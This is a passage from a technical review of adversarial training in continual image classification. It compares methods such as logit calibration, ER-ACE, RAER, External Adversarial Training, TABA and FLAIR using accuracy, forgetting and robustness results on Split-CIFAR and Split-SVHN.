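If the attack raises the aeroplane logit, the gradient on that logit grows about sixfold, so training pushes this old class down much harder. The gradient on the aeroplane logit is slightly smaller than for the unmodified image if the attack raises the bird logit instead.

Mi and colleagues assume that attacks on new images raise the probabilities of old classes. An attack that increases the loss always lowers the probability of the correct class, but any wrong class can gain that probability. Cho and colleagues describe the same mechanism but say only that the attack often raises the logit of an old class.

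Attacks on new images probably target old classes more often early in a task than later. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which gives more weight to wrong classes to which the model already assigns high probability. When a task begins, the old classes still have high logits and the model has not yet learned the new ones, so attacks tend to make it misclassify new images as old classes. Once training has lowered the old logits, another new class becomes the easier target. Mi and colleagues also expect the effect to be strongest early in each task.

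### Evidence from gradient sizes

Mi and colleagues trained ER with adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-10, using 200 stored images, and measured the size of the gradients at the output layer during training. Perturbed images produced larger gradients than clean ones, as the formula predicts. However, the size of a gradient does not show which wrong class it suppresses. The two attacks in the table produce gradients of exactly the same size, but only one harms the aeroplane class. Recording the old classes' probabilities on each new image before and after the attack would test the claim directly.

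The learner without any protection offers some indirect support. Its clean forgetting fell slightly under adversarial training, from 96.39 to 91.93 points. This learner already forgets the old classes with ordinary training, so stronger suppression can do little further damage. The extra suppression matters when stored images are keeping the old logits high.

Perturbed stored images have the opposite effect. An attack on a stored aeroplane image may raise the cat logit, and training then lowers the cat logit and raises the aeroplane logit more than it would for the clean image. Mi and colleagues state that adversarial training on stored images alone reduces clean forgetting, while adversarial training on all images increases it. They argue that there are too few stored images to offset the effect of the new ones.

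### Calibrating the logits

Mi and colleagues' remedy is anti-forgettable logit calibration (AFLC). During training, it subtracts an offset $v_i$ from each logit before computing the loss:

$$z_i^{\text{cal}}=z_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i .$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images of class $i$ in the replay memory and the current task's data combined, and $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable setting. Classes with fewer images get a larger offset. In the second task of Split-CIFAR-10, an evenly filled memory of 200 images holds 100 of each old class, while the current task's data has 5,000 of each new class. Ignoring $\alpha_i$, the offset is 4.6 for an old class and 0.7 for a new one, a gap of 3.9. By the fifth task, the memory holds only 25 images of each old class, and the gap is 5.3. With a memory of 5,120 images, the gap in the fifth task is 2.1, so the calibration has less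 effect when the memory is large.

Subtracting an extra 3.9 from the aeroplane logit in the example changes the gradients as follows:

| Perturbed image | Calibration | Aeroplane | Bird | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cat, attack raises aeroplane | No | 0.67 | 0.09 | −0.76 |
| New cat, attack raises aeroplane | Yes | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Stored aeroplane, attack raises cat | No | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
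| Stored aeroplane, attack raises cat | Yes | −0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The new image now hardly lowers the aeroplane logit and mainly trains the model to tell cats from birds. The stored image raises the aeroplane logit and lowers the cat logit more strongly than before.

To reach a low loss on a stored aeroplane image during training, the model has to give the aeroplane logit an additional lead of 3.9 over the cat logit. At test time the model uses its logits without the offset, but the lead remains and counteracts the advantage that the cat class gets from having 50 times as many training images. Researchers already use similar adjustments for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others.

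Mi and colleagues' network has outputs for all ten classes from the start. If the offset lowers only the logits of classes seen so far, future classes get a larger share of the probability, and training pushes their logits down before their own task begins. Mi and colleagues therefore give every future class the average offset of the classes seen so far, which is 2.7 in the second task of the example.

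Two details of the method are unclear. Mi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3.5 and report that a larger value protects old classes more, but adding the same constant to every offset would leave all the probabilities unchanged. $\alpha$ can only have an effect if it differs between groups of classes, and they do not specify the groups. Their training objective also includes the offset in the attack, while their algorithm computes the perturbation before applying the offset. Attacking the calibrated logits, as the objective does, would probably make the model classify the cat as a bird, so the model would rarely train on cats perturbed to look like aeroplanes.

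### What calibration achieved

Mi and colleagues tested the parts of their method on ER with TRADES, using Split-CIFAR-10 and 200 stored images. TRADES applies cross-entropy only to the clean image, so perturbed images affect training only through its penalty on changed outputs. That penalty also suppresses old classes. In the example, the attack raises the aeroplane probability from 0.11 to 0.67. The penalty lowers the perturbed image's aeroplane logit with a gradient equal to that rise, 0.56, and raises the clean image's aeroplane logit with a smaller gradient of 0.27. TRADES multiplies both gradients by the penalty's weight of 6.

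The results, with standard deviations over three runs, are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Clean forgetting | Forgetting under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER with TRADES | 22.42% ± 7.11 | 15.72% ± 0.82 | 77.25 ± 10.79 | 64.95 ± 5.58 |
| With calibration | 37.88% ± 0.54 | 18.58% ± 1.90 | 21.76 ± 0.23 | 21.77 ± 0.24 |
| With calibration and selection of stored images | 37.45% ± 5.28 | 19.81% ± 1.75 | 10.29 ± 11.36 | 9.61 ± 6.38 |
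| With calibration, selection and the future-class offset | 43.34% ± 4.27 | 19.85% ± 1.55 | 33.40 ± 11.02 | 30.78 ± 8.84 |

Calibration alone raised clean accuracy by 15.46 points, about twice the baseline's standard deviation. The 2.86-point gain under PGD-20 is less certain, given the variation between runs.

Calibration helped the model retain old classes, but part of the large drop in forgetting came from learning each new pair less well. Whatever the accuracy on the last pair, these averages imply that the first four pairs reached at least 80% clean accuracy at their best without calibration, and at most 69% with it. Under PGD-20, they reached at least 65% without calibration and at most 45% with it.

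The future-class offset seems to restore some of this learning. It raised clean accuracy by 5.89 points but hardly changed robust accuracy, and forgetting more than tripled. The averages imply that best accuracy on the first four pairs rose from at most 57% to at least 63%, so the model had more to forget. Mi and colleagues also conclude that the adjustment helps with new tasks.

With the task label, calibration alone raised clean accuracy only from 78.79% to 81.66%, and PGD-20 accuracy from 51.33% to 53.64%. Classes in the same task share an offset, so it cancels out when the model compares them.

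The *Supplementary Materials* give results for three values of $\alpha$, without selection or the future-class offset:

| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Clean forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.85% ± 3.26 | 17.56% ± 1.40 | 47.53 ± 21.21 |
| 3.5 | 37.88% ± 0.54 | 18.58% ± 1.90 | 21.76 ± 0.23 |
| 7 | 35.92% ± 0.88 | 13.89% ± 0.63 | 20.99 ± 6.03 |

With $\alpha$ at 0, the offset depends only on the number of images per class, and this setting produced the whole gain in clean accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ to 3.5 mainly made the results more consistent and reduced forgetting. With $\alpha$ at 7, PGD-20 accuracy fell to 13.89%, below the 15.72% without calibration, while clean accuracy dropped by only two points. Mi and colleagues explain that too large an offset prevents the model from learning the current task properly.

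### A separate loss for new classes

Cho and colleagues remove the push on old classes altogether. While their model learns task $t$, the classification loss uses only the logits of the new classes $C_t$ and treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{new}}=-\log\sigma(z_y)-\sum_{i\in C_t,\;i\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a single logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Old logits do not appear in this loss, so its gradient with respect to them is zero, even if the attack makes the model classify a cat as an aeroplane.

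Cho and colleagues introduced the separation mainly to make distillation work. If the previous model gave the cat photograph a fairly high aeroplane score, distillation pushes the new model to keep that score high, while cross-entropy pushes it to lower the score. An attack that raises the aeroplane logit increases the cross-entropy gradient and worsens the conflict. After the separation, classification trains the new outputs and distillation trains the old ones. The two losses can still conflict because both sets of outputs depend on the same features.

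Their results on Split-CIFAR-10 without stored images show that separation and distillation depend on each other. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Classification loss | Without distillation | With distillation on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over all classes | 18.98% / 16.27% | 18.98% / 16.28% |
| Binary loss on new classes only | 22.55% / 9.23% | 40.24% / 14.77% |

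Adding distillation to ordinary cross-entropy changed nothing, and the model still retained only the last pair. Separating the losses without distillation raised clean accuracy by less than four points, while combining the two changes more than doubled it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the distillation term takes a different form in the two rows that include it.

Separation alone fails because it protects the old outputs from direct pressure but does not preserve the features they depend on. As the network adapts to birds and cats, the aeroplane output receives different features and stops recognising aeroplanes. This may also explain the low AutoAttack accuracy of 9.23%. The model classifies few old images correctly, but the old outputs can still produce high scores, so an attacker can use them as wrong answers for new images.

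A replay memory reduces the conflict between the old and new objectives. With 2,000 stored images, I-AdaAD, which combines distillation with cross-entropy over all classes, reached 52.06% clean accuracy and 27.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training without distillation reached 52.73% and 23.86%. The two objectives therefore do not always cancel out, even when they act on the same logits.

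### Leaving old classes out for new images

X-DER and ER-ACE keep cross-entropy but exclude the old classes when the image belongs to a new class. In the example, the loss for the perturbed cat compares only bird and cat, so the gradients become 0 for aeroplane, 0.27 for bird and −0.27 for cat. The loss for stored images still compares old and new classes.

Mi and colleagues describe X-DER's masking as an extreme case of calibration, with an infinite offset on old classes for new images and no offset for stored images. They argue that this separation keeps the model from learning new classes well. In experiments with 200 stored images, they replaced the masking in adversarially trained X-DER with calibration and added their method of selecting stored images. Clean accuracy rose from 34.04% to 43.25%. PGD-20 accuracy rose only from 16.82% to 17.22%, less than the variation between runs. Because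 they also changed how they selected stored images, the gain in clean accuracy may not come from calibration alone.

ER-ACE is easier to compare with ER, because the treatment of new images is the main difference between their losses. Cho and colleagues trained adversarial versions of both on CIFAR and on Split-SVHN, a sequence of five pairs of digits from photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Stored images | ER: clean | ER-ACE: clean | ER: AutoAttack | ER-ACE: AutoAttack |
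|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 500 | 32.77% | 52.42% | 17.71% | 13.12% |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 52.03% | 62.93% | 23.85% | 19.57% |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | 500 | 10.95% | 22.11% | 5.27% | 3.53% |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 18.09% | 31.87% | 6.82% | 6.74% |
| Split-SVHN | 500 | 35.61% | 67.58% | 8.94% | 19.07% |
| Split-SVHN | 2,000 | 57.76% | 78.36% | 17.51% | 26.68% |

ER-ACE had higher clean accuracy in every row. Its AutoAttack accuracy was lower in three of the four CIFAR rows and almost equal in the fourth, but much higher on house numbers. Cho and colleagues also tested MobileNetV2, a smaller network, with 2,000 stored images. On Split-CIFAR-10, ER-ACE again raised clean accuracy, from 51.14% to 62.76%, but lowered AutoAttack accuracy, from 22.35% to 18.14%.

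### Why clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls

The gradient that suppresses an old class also makes the model more robust. When an attack makes a cat (a new class) look like an aeroplane (an old class), cross-entropy lowers the aeroplane logit on that image. This harms the aeroplane class in general, but it also trains the model to recognise cats despite such perturbations. ER-ACE removes both effects. New images no longer train the model to avoid mistaking them for old classes, so only the few stored images train it to separate new classes from old ones.

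Restoring the old classes also gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, which makes the newest pair of classes harder to defend. The model now classifies many clean images of old classes correctly, but it was trained on few examples of them, so the margin is often small and an attack can easily overcome it.

The last pair of classes contributes a fifth of the average robust accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10. If its robust accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the average drops by 8 points, and the four older pairs must gain an average of 10 points each to offset this. Clean accuracy can rise a great deal before the older pairs gain that much robust accuracy.

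Cho and colleagues' forgetting scores support this explanation. With 2,000 stored images on Split-CIFAR-10, their figures imply that ER's accuracy under PGD-20 averaged 70.7% just after learning each pair of classes, compared with 38.6% for ER-ACE. ER-ACE forgot less afterwards, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 4.

On house numbers, the same calculation gives about 67% for ER just after each task and 47% for ER-ACE. These figures are approximate because the digits have unequal numbers of test images. ER-ACE started about 20 points lower but lost about 26 fewer points to forgetting, so it ended 6 points ahead. Digits vary less in appearance than animals and vehicles, so a small memory may represent the old classes well enough to give them a safer margin.

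A moderate offset keeps part of the useful gradient. The results for $\alpha$ are consistent with this, since PGD-20 accuracy was highest at the middle value and lowest at the largest, though the difference between 0 and 3.5 is within the variation between runs. The best offset probably also depends on how many images the memory holds, but Mi and colleagues tested these three values only with 200 stored images.

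## The replay memory and the shortage of old data

Logit calibration protects old classes from new images, but what the network can still learn about an old class depends on the few images of it in the replay memory. Mi and colleagues trained ER on Split-CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs per task, so the network trains on each new image 50 times during a task. If each batch of new images is paired with an equal number of stored ones, it trains on each stored image about 2,500 times with a memory of 200 images and about 98 times with a memory of 5,120, using a new perturbation each time.

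By the last task, the smaller memory holds only about 25 aeroplane images, which random crops and flips vary a little. After thousands of repetitions, a network can learn to classify these images and their perturbed versions without becoming robust on other aeroplanes.

### Overfitting and the direction of attacks

Mi and colleagues argue that this overfitting also distorts the attacks used in training. With only a few aeroplane images to learn from, the network learns a decision boundary that fits the peculiarities of those images. PGD pushes images towards that boundary, so its perturbations reflect the same peculiarities. The network then learns to resist perturbations that differ from those PGD would produce against a network trained on every aeroplane image.

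To check this, they compared the gradients of a robust continual learner with those of a robust model trained jointly on all ten classes. Their measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g,h)=\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|_2\,\|h\|_2},$$

which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They plot the similarities for ER with adversarial training on a scale from 0.10 to 0.40, without printing exact values. Similarity was higher with 5,120 stored images than with 200, and it rose when they added their own method.

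Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the two models do have something in common. The plot has no baseline for two joint models trained from different random seeds, so it is unclear how similar the two models should be. Two joint models would also differ, since Mądry and colleagues found that attacks computed on an independently trained copy work less well than direct ones. A continual learner with a similarity near 0.4 would be nearly normal if two joint models also had a similarity of 0.4, but far from normal if they had 0.9.

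Mi and colleagues call the difference "gradient obfuscation", and more specifically "shattered gradients". Athalye and colleagues used both terms for defences whose gradients mislead an attacker. But an overfitted continual learner's gradients are correct for its own loss, and they differ from the joint model's because the two models have learned different boundaries.

The attack results don't show the usual symptoms of obfuscation either, except possibly the low accuracy of the TRADES baseline under RayS. For ER with adversarial training and 200 stored images, accuracy was less than one point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. If obfuscated gradients had made PGD fail, AutoAttack should have found many more adversarial images. For TRADES on Split-CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, the method meant to relieve the obfuscation even widened the gap between the two attacks from 0.32 to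 2.43 points, probably because the model forgot fewer classes.

"Overfitting to the memory" would be a more accurate name. A more direct test of this overfitting would be to attack the stored images and unseen images of the same classes, then compare the model's accuracy on the two sets.

### Choosing images that resist attack

Mi and colleagues try to reduce the overfitting by choosing more carefully which images to store. Training already runs ten PGD steps on each image. Their rule, robustness-aware experience replay (RAER), counts the steps after which the network misclassifies the image, which adds almost no computing time. If the network misclassifies a photograph of a cat from the fourth step onwards, the count is 7, and if only from the seventh, it is 4. The memory stores a random sample of the images with counts below 5.

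The idea is that an image with a high count lies close to the boundary and may be untypical, such as a cat that looks like a bird. When the memory holds only 25 images of a class, one such image can shift the boundary a long way. Mi and colleagues point out that continual learning and adversarial training more often favour images near the boundary.

They tested the rule alone, without calibration, on ER with TRADES and 200 stored images from Split-CIFAR-10:

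| Images eligible for storage | Class-incremental: clean | Class-incremental: PGD-20 | Task-incremental: clean | Task-incremental: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.42% ± 7.1 | 15.72% ± 0.8 | 78.79% ± 0.8 | 51.33% ± 2.3 |
| Count of 9 or less | 18.04% ± 0.6 | 15.31% ± 0.2 | 80.38% ± 0.2 | 59.88% ± 1.2 |
| Count of 4 or less | 18.21% ± 0.3 | 15.50% ± 0.1 | 80.52% ± 0.7 | 59.50% ± 1.8 |
| Count of 0 | 18.35% ± 0.9 | 15.06% ± 0.2 | 79.62% ± 0.2 | 56.92% ± 0.4 |

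In the class-incremental setting, selection alone did not help. Mi and colleagues explain that new images suppress the old classes so strongly that better stored images make no difference. When they added selection to calibration, PGD-20 accuracy rose by 1.23 points. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, so three runs are too few to confirm it.

With the task label, the standard rule raised PGD-20 accuracy by 8.17 points to 59.50%, about the same as the 59.41% from the full method with calibration. Selection therefore helps the network distinguish the two classes of an old pair under attack, but does not help it compare classes from different tasks.

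The mildest version of the rule worked just as well. It excludes only images that the network misclassified after all ten steps, many of which it probably got wrong before the attack began. The benefit may therefore come more from leaving out images the network never learned than from preferring especially robust ones. Storing only images that the network classified correctly at every step gave a smaller gain, which Mi and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

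Selection rules designed for ordinary continual learning did no better than random selection. GSS chooses images whose gradients differ from one another, and ASER estimates how much each image contributes to remembering old classes and separating them from new ones. With adversarial training and 200 stored images, random selection reached 28.18% clean accuracy and 17.86% accuracy under PGD-20. GSS reached 27.59% and 16.67%, and ASER reached 18.85% and 14.06%. ASER trained for 20 epochs per task and the other two for 50, which may explain part of ASER's lower accuracy.

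A selection rule can also do little when the memory is tiny. Calibration and selection together raised the PGD-20 accuracy of ER with standard adversarial training by 0.54 points when the memory held 200 images and by 4.03 points when it held 5,120. Calibration has less effect with a large memory, so selection may account for much of the larger gain. However, Mi and colleagues tested the two separately only with 200 images.

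The clean accuracy for that smaller memory is uncertain. The main paper gives 35.68% for ER with standard adversarial training and the full method. The *Supplementary Materials* repeat this figure in one table but give 47.70% in another for what appears to be the same set-up. The gain over the 28.18% baseline is therefore either 7.5 or 19.5 points.

### Unequal classes and a shifted boundary

Kwon and Kim blame the imbalance between old and new classes. Adversarial training perturbs every image in a batch, so a class with nine times as many images produces nine times as many attacks. Some of the perturbed images end up near the smaller class, which has few clean images to counter them. Training then moves the decision boundary into the smaller class.

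They demonstrated this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of 1,000 points each. They trained a small network with three hidden units on classes that were either equal in size or in a 1:9 ratio, with and without ten-step PGD. The test classes were always equal in size.

| Training data | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | No | 100.0% | 43.6% |
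| Equal classes | Yes | 99.2% | 69.6% |
| Ratio of 1:9 | No | 100.0% | 46.2% |
| Ratio of 1:9 | Yes | 93.4% | 52.6% |

In the toy network, adversarial training on classes of equal size lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 26.0. When the classes were unequal, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.4. Imbalance without adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, so the damage comes from combining the two. If all the clean errors fell on the smaller class, its accuracy was about 87%. The network saw both classes throughout training, so forgetting did not contribute to these results.

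In the toy problem, the smaller class had both fewer attacks and fewer distinct points, so the results do not separate the two effects. In replay, the two shortages can differ widely in size. If every batch in the fifth task of Split-CIFAR-10 contains 32 new and 32 stored images, each new class gets about 16 of them and each old class about 4, so new classes are attacked about four times as often. But each new class has 5,000 distinct images and each old class has 25, a ratio of 200:1. Repeating each point of the smaller class nine times in the toy problem would show which shortage causes the damage.

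### External Adversarial Training

Kwon and Kim respond with External Adversarial Training (EAT), which moves the attacks to a separate network. Suppose the new task is to distinguish birds from cats:

1. A new network with the same architecture as the continual learner starts from random parameters.
2. It trains adversarially on birds and cats alone for ten epochs.
3. PGD uses this external network to create perturbed versions of the birds and cats, and the procedure then deletes the network.
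4. The continual learner trains on the clean birds and cats, their perturbed versions and the stored images. It uses the ordinary loss, with no attacks on its own parameters.
5. A random selection of images from the task enters the memory.

The external network was not trained on aeroplanes, so its attacks make cats look like birds. The continual learner therefore does not train on cats perturbed to look like aeroplanes, which would suppress the old aeroplane class most strongly.

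Kwon and Kim also tried attacking only the new images, but with the continual learner's own gradients, and report that this lowered accuracy. They then counted how often attacks in each version crossed from the current task to an earlier one. This count would help test whether attacks on new images target old classes, but the result is hard to interpret. They label the plot as the rate of attacks on previous tasks and report a higher rate for EAT, yet conclude that EAT avoids these attacks better, so either the label or the conclusion must be reversed.

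On Split-CIFAR-10, EAT had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (AT) in every comparison. Robust accuracy here is for PGD with four steps:

| Learner | Stored images | Clean, AT | Clean, EAT | Robust, AT | Robust, EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 200 | 45.52% | 50.16% | 18.39% | 20.08% |
| ER | 500 | 58.18% | 62.76% | 16.68% | 23.43% |
| DER | 200 | 40.62% | 52.21% | 20.38% | 21.39% |
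| DER | 500 | 54.82% | 60.10% | 18.18% | 18.70% |
| DER++ | 200 | 50.51% | 57.78% | 23.49% | 24.00% |
| DER++ | 500 | 61.59% | 64.10% | 22.27% | 23.11% |

Clean accuracy rose by 2.5 to 11.6 points. The only clear rise in robust accuracy was 6.75 points, for ER with 500 stored images. For DER and DER++, robust accuracy rose by about one point or less, within the variation between runs.

Results for individual pairs fit the explanation that EAT protects old classes. With ER, EAT gave higher clean accuracy on the two oldest pairs, while ordinary adversarial training was slightly better on the recent ones. EAT was more robust on all five pairs. Its lead in robustness appeared when the second task arrived and stayed about the same until the end.

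EAT also seems to provide robustness without reducing clean accuracy, which is a reason for caution. With 200 stored images, ER with EAT had slightly higher clean accuracy (50.16%) than ER without any adversarial training (49.50%). In Mi and colleagues' joint training, robustness came with a drop of more than 12 points in clean accuracy. A likely explanation is that EAT trains for a weaker kind of robustness. Ordinary adversarial training recomputes each attack against the model's current parameters, while EAT uses a fixed set of perturbed images made with another network. A model can learn to classify those images and still be vulnerable to attacks computed on itself.

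Kwon and Kim's results are good evidence that EAT preserves clean accuracy better than ordinary adversarial training. The evidence that EAT makes models more robust is weak, because the four-step attack was too weak to settle the question and Kwon and Kim did not use AutoAttack.

They describe EAT as needing more computation because it trains an additional network for each task. To reduce this computation, they replaced PGD in training with a single-step attack, which takes about a quarter of the time. With 500 stored images, ER then reached 62.43% clean accuracy and 18.21% robust accuracy with EAT, compared with 59.28% and 15.80% with ordinary adversarial training.

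### Mixing old and new images

Bai and colleagues make more use of the stored images by blending them with new ones. Their Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA) builds on iCaRL with adversarial training and a memory of 2,000 typical images. During each epoch, TABA records which images the network misclassifies after the attack and uses them as the boundary images for the next epoch. Like the count in RAER, this record requires no extra computation.

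TABA then takes one boundary image $x_o$ from the memory and one, $x_n$, from the new task and mixes both the pixels and the labels:

$$\bar x=\lambda x_o+(1-\lambda)x_n,\qquad \bar y=\lambda y_o+(1-\lambda)y_n,\qquad \lambda\in[0.45,\,0.55].$$

With $\lambda=0.52$, mixing a stored aeroplane image with a new cat image gives an image that is 52% aeroplane and 48% cat, with a label in the same proportions. PGD perturbs this image like any other, and the network trains on it with both the classification and the distillation loss. These mixed images lie between an old class and a new one, where it is most important to preserve the network's decision boundary.

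TABA adapts an older technique called Mixup, which blends any two training images in any proportion. In the last stage of Split-CIFAR-10, the training data consists of 2,000 stored images and 10,000 new ones. If pairs were chosen at random, about 69% would contain two new images and only 28% one old and one new. TABA includes an old image in every pair. The 2,000 stored images can form up to 20 million pairs with the new ones, so the network rarely sees the same blend twice, but the blends add no new information about old classes such as aeroplanes.

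Bai and colleagues divided both datasets into five stages, with two classes per stage for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 and used PGD with seven steps of 2/255 for both training and testing. They also tried storing some boundary images in the memory, as an alternative to blending:

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
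|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 67.17% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 58.31% | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.36% | 36.83% | 16.71% | 46.67% | 16.67% | 9.99% |
| With boundary images in memory | 66.52% | 36.91% | 10.88% | 38.08% | 14.15% | 6.51% |
| With Mixup | 46.96% | 33.11% | 20.36% | 46.58% | 16.86% | 10.03% |
| With TABA | 65.97% | 38.41% | 19.74% | 45.16% | 18.71% | 11.21% |

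On CIFAR-10, TABA raised clean accuracy by 5.61 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 3.03, recovering most of the clean accuracy that iCaRL had lost through adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.22 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.51. Bai and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Another experiment split CIFAR-100 into stages of randomly chosen size, from 5 to 45 classes, with results averaged over three runs. TABA again raised accuracy under AutoAttack, from 9.71% to 11.43%, but lowered clean accuracy from 44.55% to 42.79%.

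The seven-step PGD attack greatly overstates robustness here. For iCaRL with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was less than half of PGD accuracy. Storing boundary images does not appear to hurt accuracy under PGD (36.91%), but it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by almost six points.

Storing boundary images lowered AutoAttack accuracy on both datasets, which supports Mi and colleagues' decision to keep them out of the memory. The two methods are more compatible than they seem, because TABA uses boundary images during training while the memory holds typical images.

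It is less clear that choosing boundary images for the blends is useful. Bai and colleagues turned Mixup into TABA one change at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Blending method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 46.96% | 20.36% |
| Using only boundary images | 54.84% | 15.45% |
| Also pairing each old image with a new one | 59.61% | 15.87% |
| Also limiting $\lambda$ to 0.45–0.55 | 65.97% | 19.74% |

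Clean accuracy rose with every change. AutoAttack accuracy fell by almost five points when Mixup used only boundary images, and recovered when the two mixed images also had nearly equal weight. A run with nearly equal weights but randomly chosen images would show whether the boundary images contribute anything.

### Images from outside the benchmark

Selection and blending use only the images already in memory, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues finds more. It uses the few stored images to search a large unlabelled collection for similar ones, then trains the network to reproduce the previous version's outputs on them. This addresses the shortage of old data more directly than the other methods do. Zhai and colleagues found that unlabelled images can also improve robustness.

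It also depends on a good source. Their main source was 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR's images come from. It therefore probably contained many more pictures of the old classes in the same style, which would not be guaranteed in a real application. Mi and colleagues note that the collection has since been withdrawn over privacy concerns, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiments.

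Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the available images, so it needs no outside data. Cho and colleagues, who list the lack of training data among the main obstacles to robust continual learning, tested FLAIR+, a version of their method with stronger augmentation. Without a replay memory, the stronger augmentation raised both clean and robust accuracy. With a memory on Split-CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 27.65% to 30.06% but lowered clean accuracy from 63.81% to 61.29%.

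With a replay memory, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by about one point for each point of robustness it added. The model kept 49% of its correct answers under AutoAttack, up from 43%. Altered copies make it harder to memorise individual images, which probably helps robustness, but they still show the same objects as the stored images.

Synthetic images brought the largest gains in joint training, but they may give a method an unfair advantage in continual learning. A generator that can produce images of aeroplanes has learned from such images, so it acts as a memory of the old class. A fair comparison would have to count the generator's size and its training data.

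### A vision transformer with the same memory

Mi and colleagues repeated one experiment with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They used Split-CIFAR-10, 200 stored images and an adversarial training recipe designed for transformers. The full method in the table combines logit calibration with RAER:

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Clean forgetting |
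|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ER with adversarial training | 28.18% | 17.86% | 16.94% | 80.58 |
| ResNet-18 | With the full method | 35.68% | 18.40% | 18.16% | 71.18 |
| ViT | ER with adversarial training | 29.22% | 18.05% | 17.71% | 77.33 |
| ViT | With the full method | 40.41% | 30.42% | 30.24% | 43.77 |

Without the full method, the two networks performed almost equally, so the transformer alone did not solve the problem of a small memory. Adding the full method raised the transformer's AutoAttack accuracy by 12.53 points, compared with 1.22 for ResNet-18. The transformer with 200 stored images then matched ResNet-18 with 5,120, which reached 30.49% with the same method. The transformer's standard deviations were below 0.7 points in clean accuracy and below 0.5 under attack, so chance does not explain the difference.

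Pretraining could explain the difference between the two networks. If the transformer had already learned general features from another image collection, it would have less to learn from 25 stored aeroplanes. Those features might not help until calibration stopped new images from suppressing the old classes. Mi and colleagues give few details of how they trained the transformer, and they compare the networks on only one dataset and one memory size. Running both networks with and without pretraining would show whether the architecture or the additional data made the difference.

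## Keeping the model stable around old images

A robust network gives nearly the same output for an image and for every permitted perturbation of it. Logit calibration and better stored images help a network recognise old classes, but neither directly preserves this stability around old images. Cho and colleagues found that learning new classes destroys this stability, and designed FLAIR to preserve it through the training loss. Other researchers restrict or generate the network's weights for the same purpose.

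### How a network loses its flatness

Researchers call a network flat around an image if small changes to the image barely change its output or its loss. Suppose $f(x)$ is the aeroplane logit for a photograph of an aeroplane. If the logit is close to linear near the photograph, an attacker does the most damage by moving every pixel value by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers it. The total change is

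$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

If the absolute gradients of the 3,072 pixel values add up to 30, an attack with a limit of 8/255 can lower the logit by about 0.94. If they add up to 300, the drop can be 9.4, which would change most predictions. The drop also depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Curvature is measured by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

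Adversarial training keeps the gradient and curvature of the loss small. *Class Incremental Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023), an early version of the FLAIR paper, measured both as networks learned the ten tasks of Split-CIFAR-100. Both kept rising with each new task in every baseline it tested, a problem the paper named "flatness forgetting".

In the published version, Cho and colleagues define gradient forgetting (GF) and Hessian forgetting (HF):

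$$\mathrm{GF}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E_{x\sim D_i}\big\|\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\big\|_2,\qquad
\mathrm{HF}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E_{x\sim D_i}\big\|H_T(x)-H_i(x)\big\|_F .$$

Here $f_i$ is the model just after task $i$, $f_T$ is the final model, $D_i$ holds the test images of task $i$, and $H$ is the Hessian. Both measures compare the final model with the model that had just learned the task. Cho and colleagues report them for the methods they tested without stored images:

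| Method | GF, Split-CIFAR-10 | GF, Split-CIFAR-100 | HF, Split-CIFAR-10 | HF, Split-CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 1.832 | 2.184 | 2.475 |
| EWC with adversarial training | 1.834 | 1.745 | 2.841 | 2.629 |
| R-LwF-MC | 0.994 | 0.895 | 1.204 | 1.052 |
| FLAIR without its flatness term | 0.964 | 0.561 | 1.139 | 0.616 |
| FLAIR | 0.582 | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.539 |
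| FLAIR+ (with stronger augmentation) | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.657 | 0.463 |

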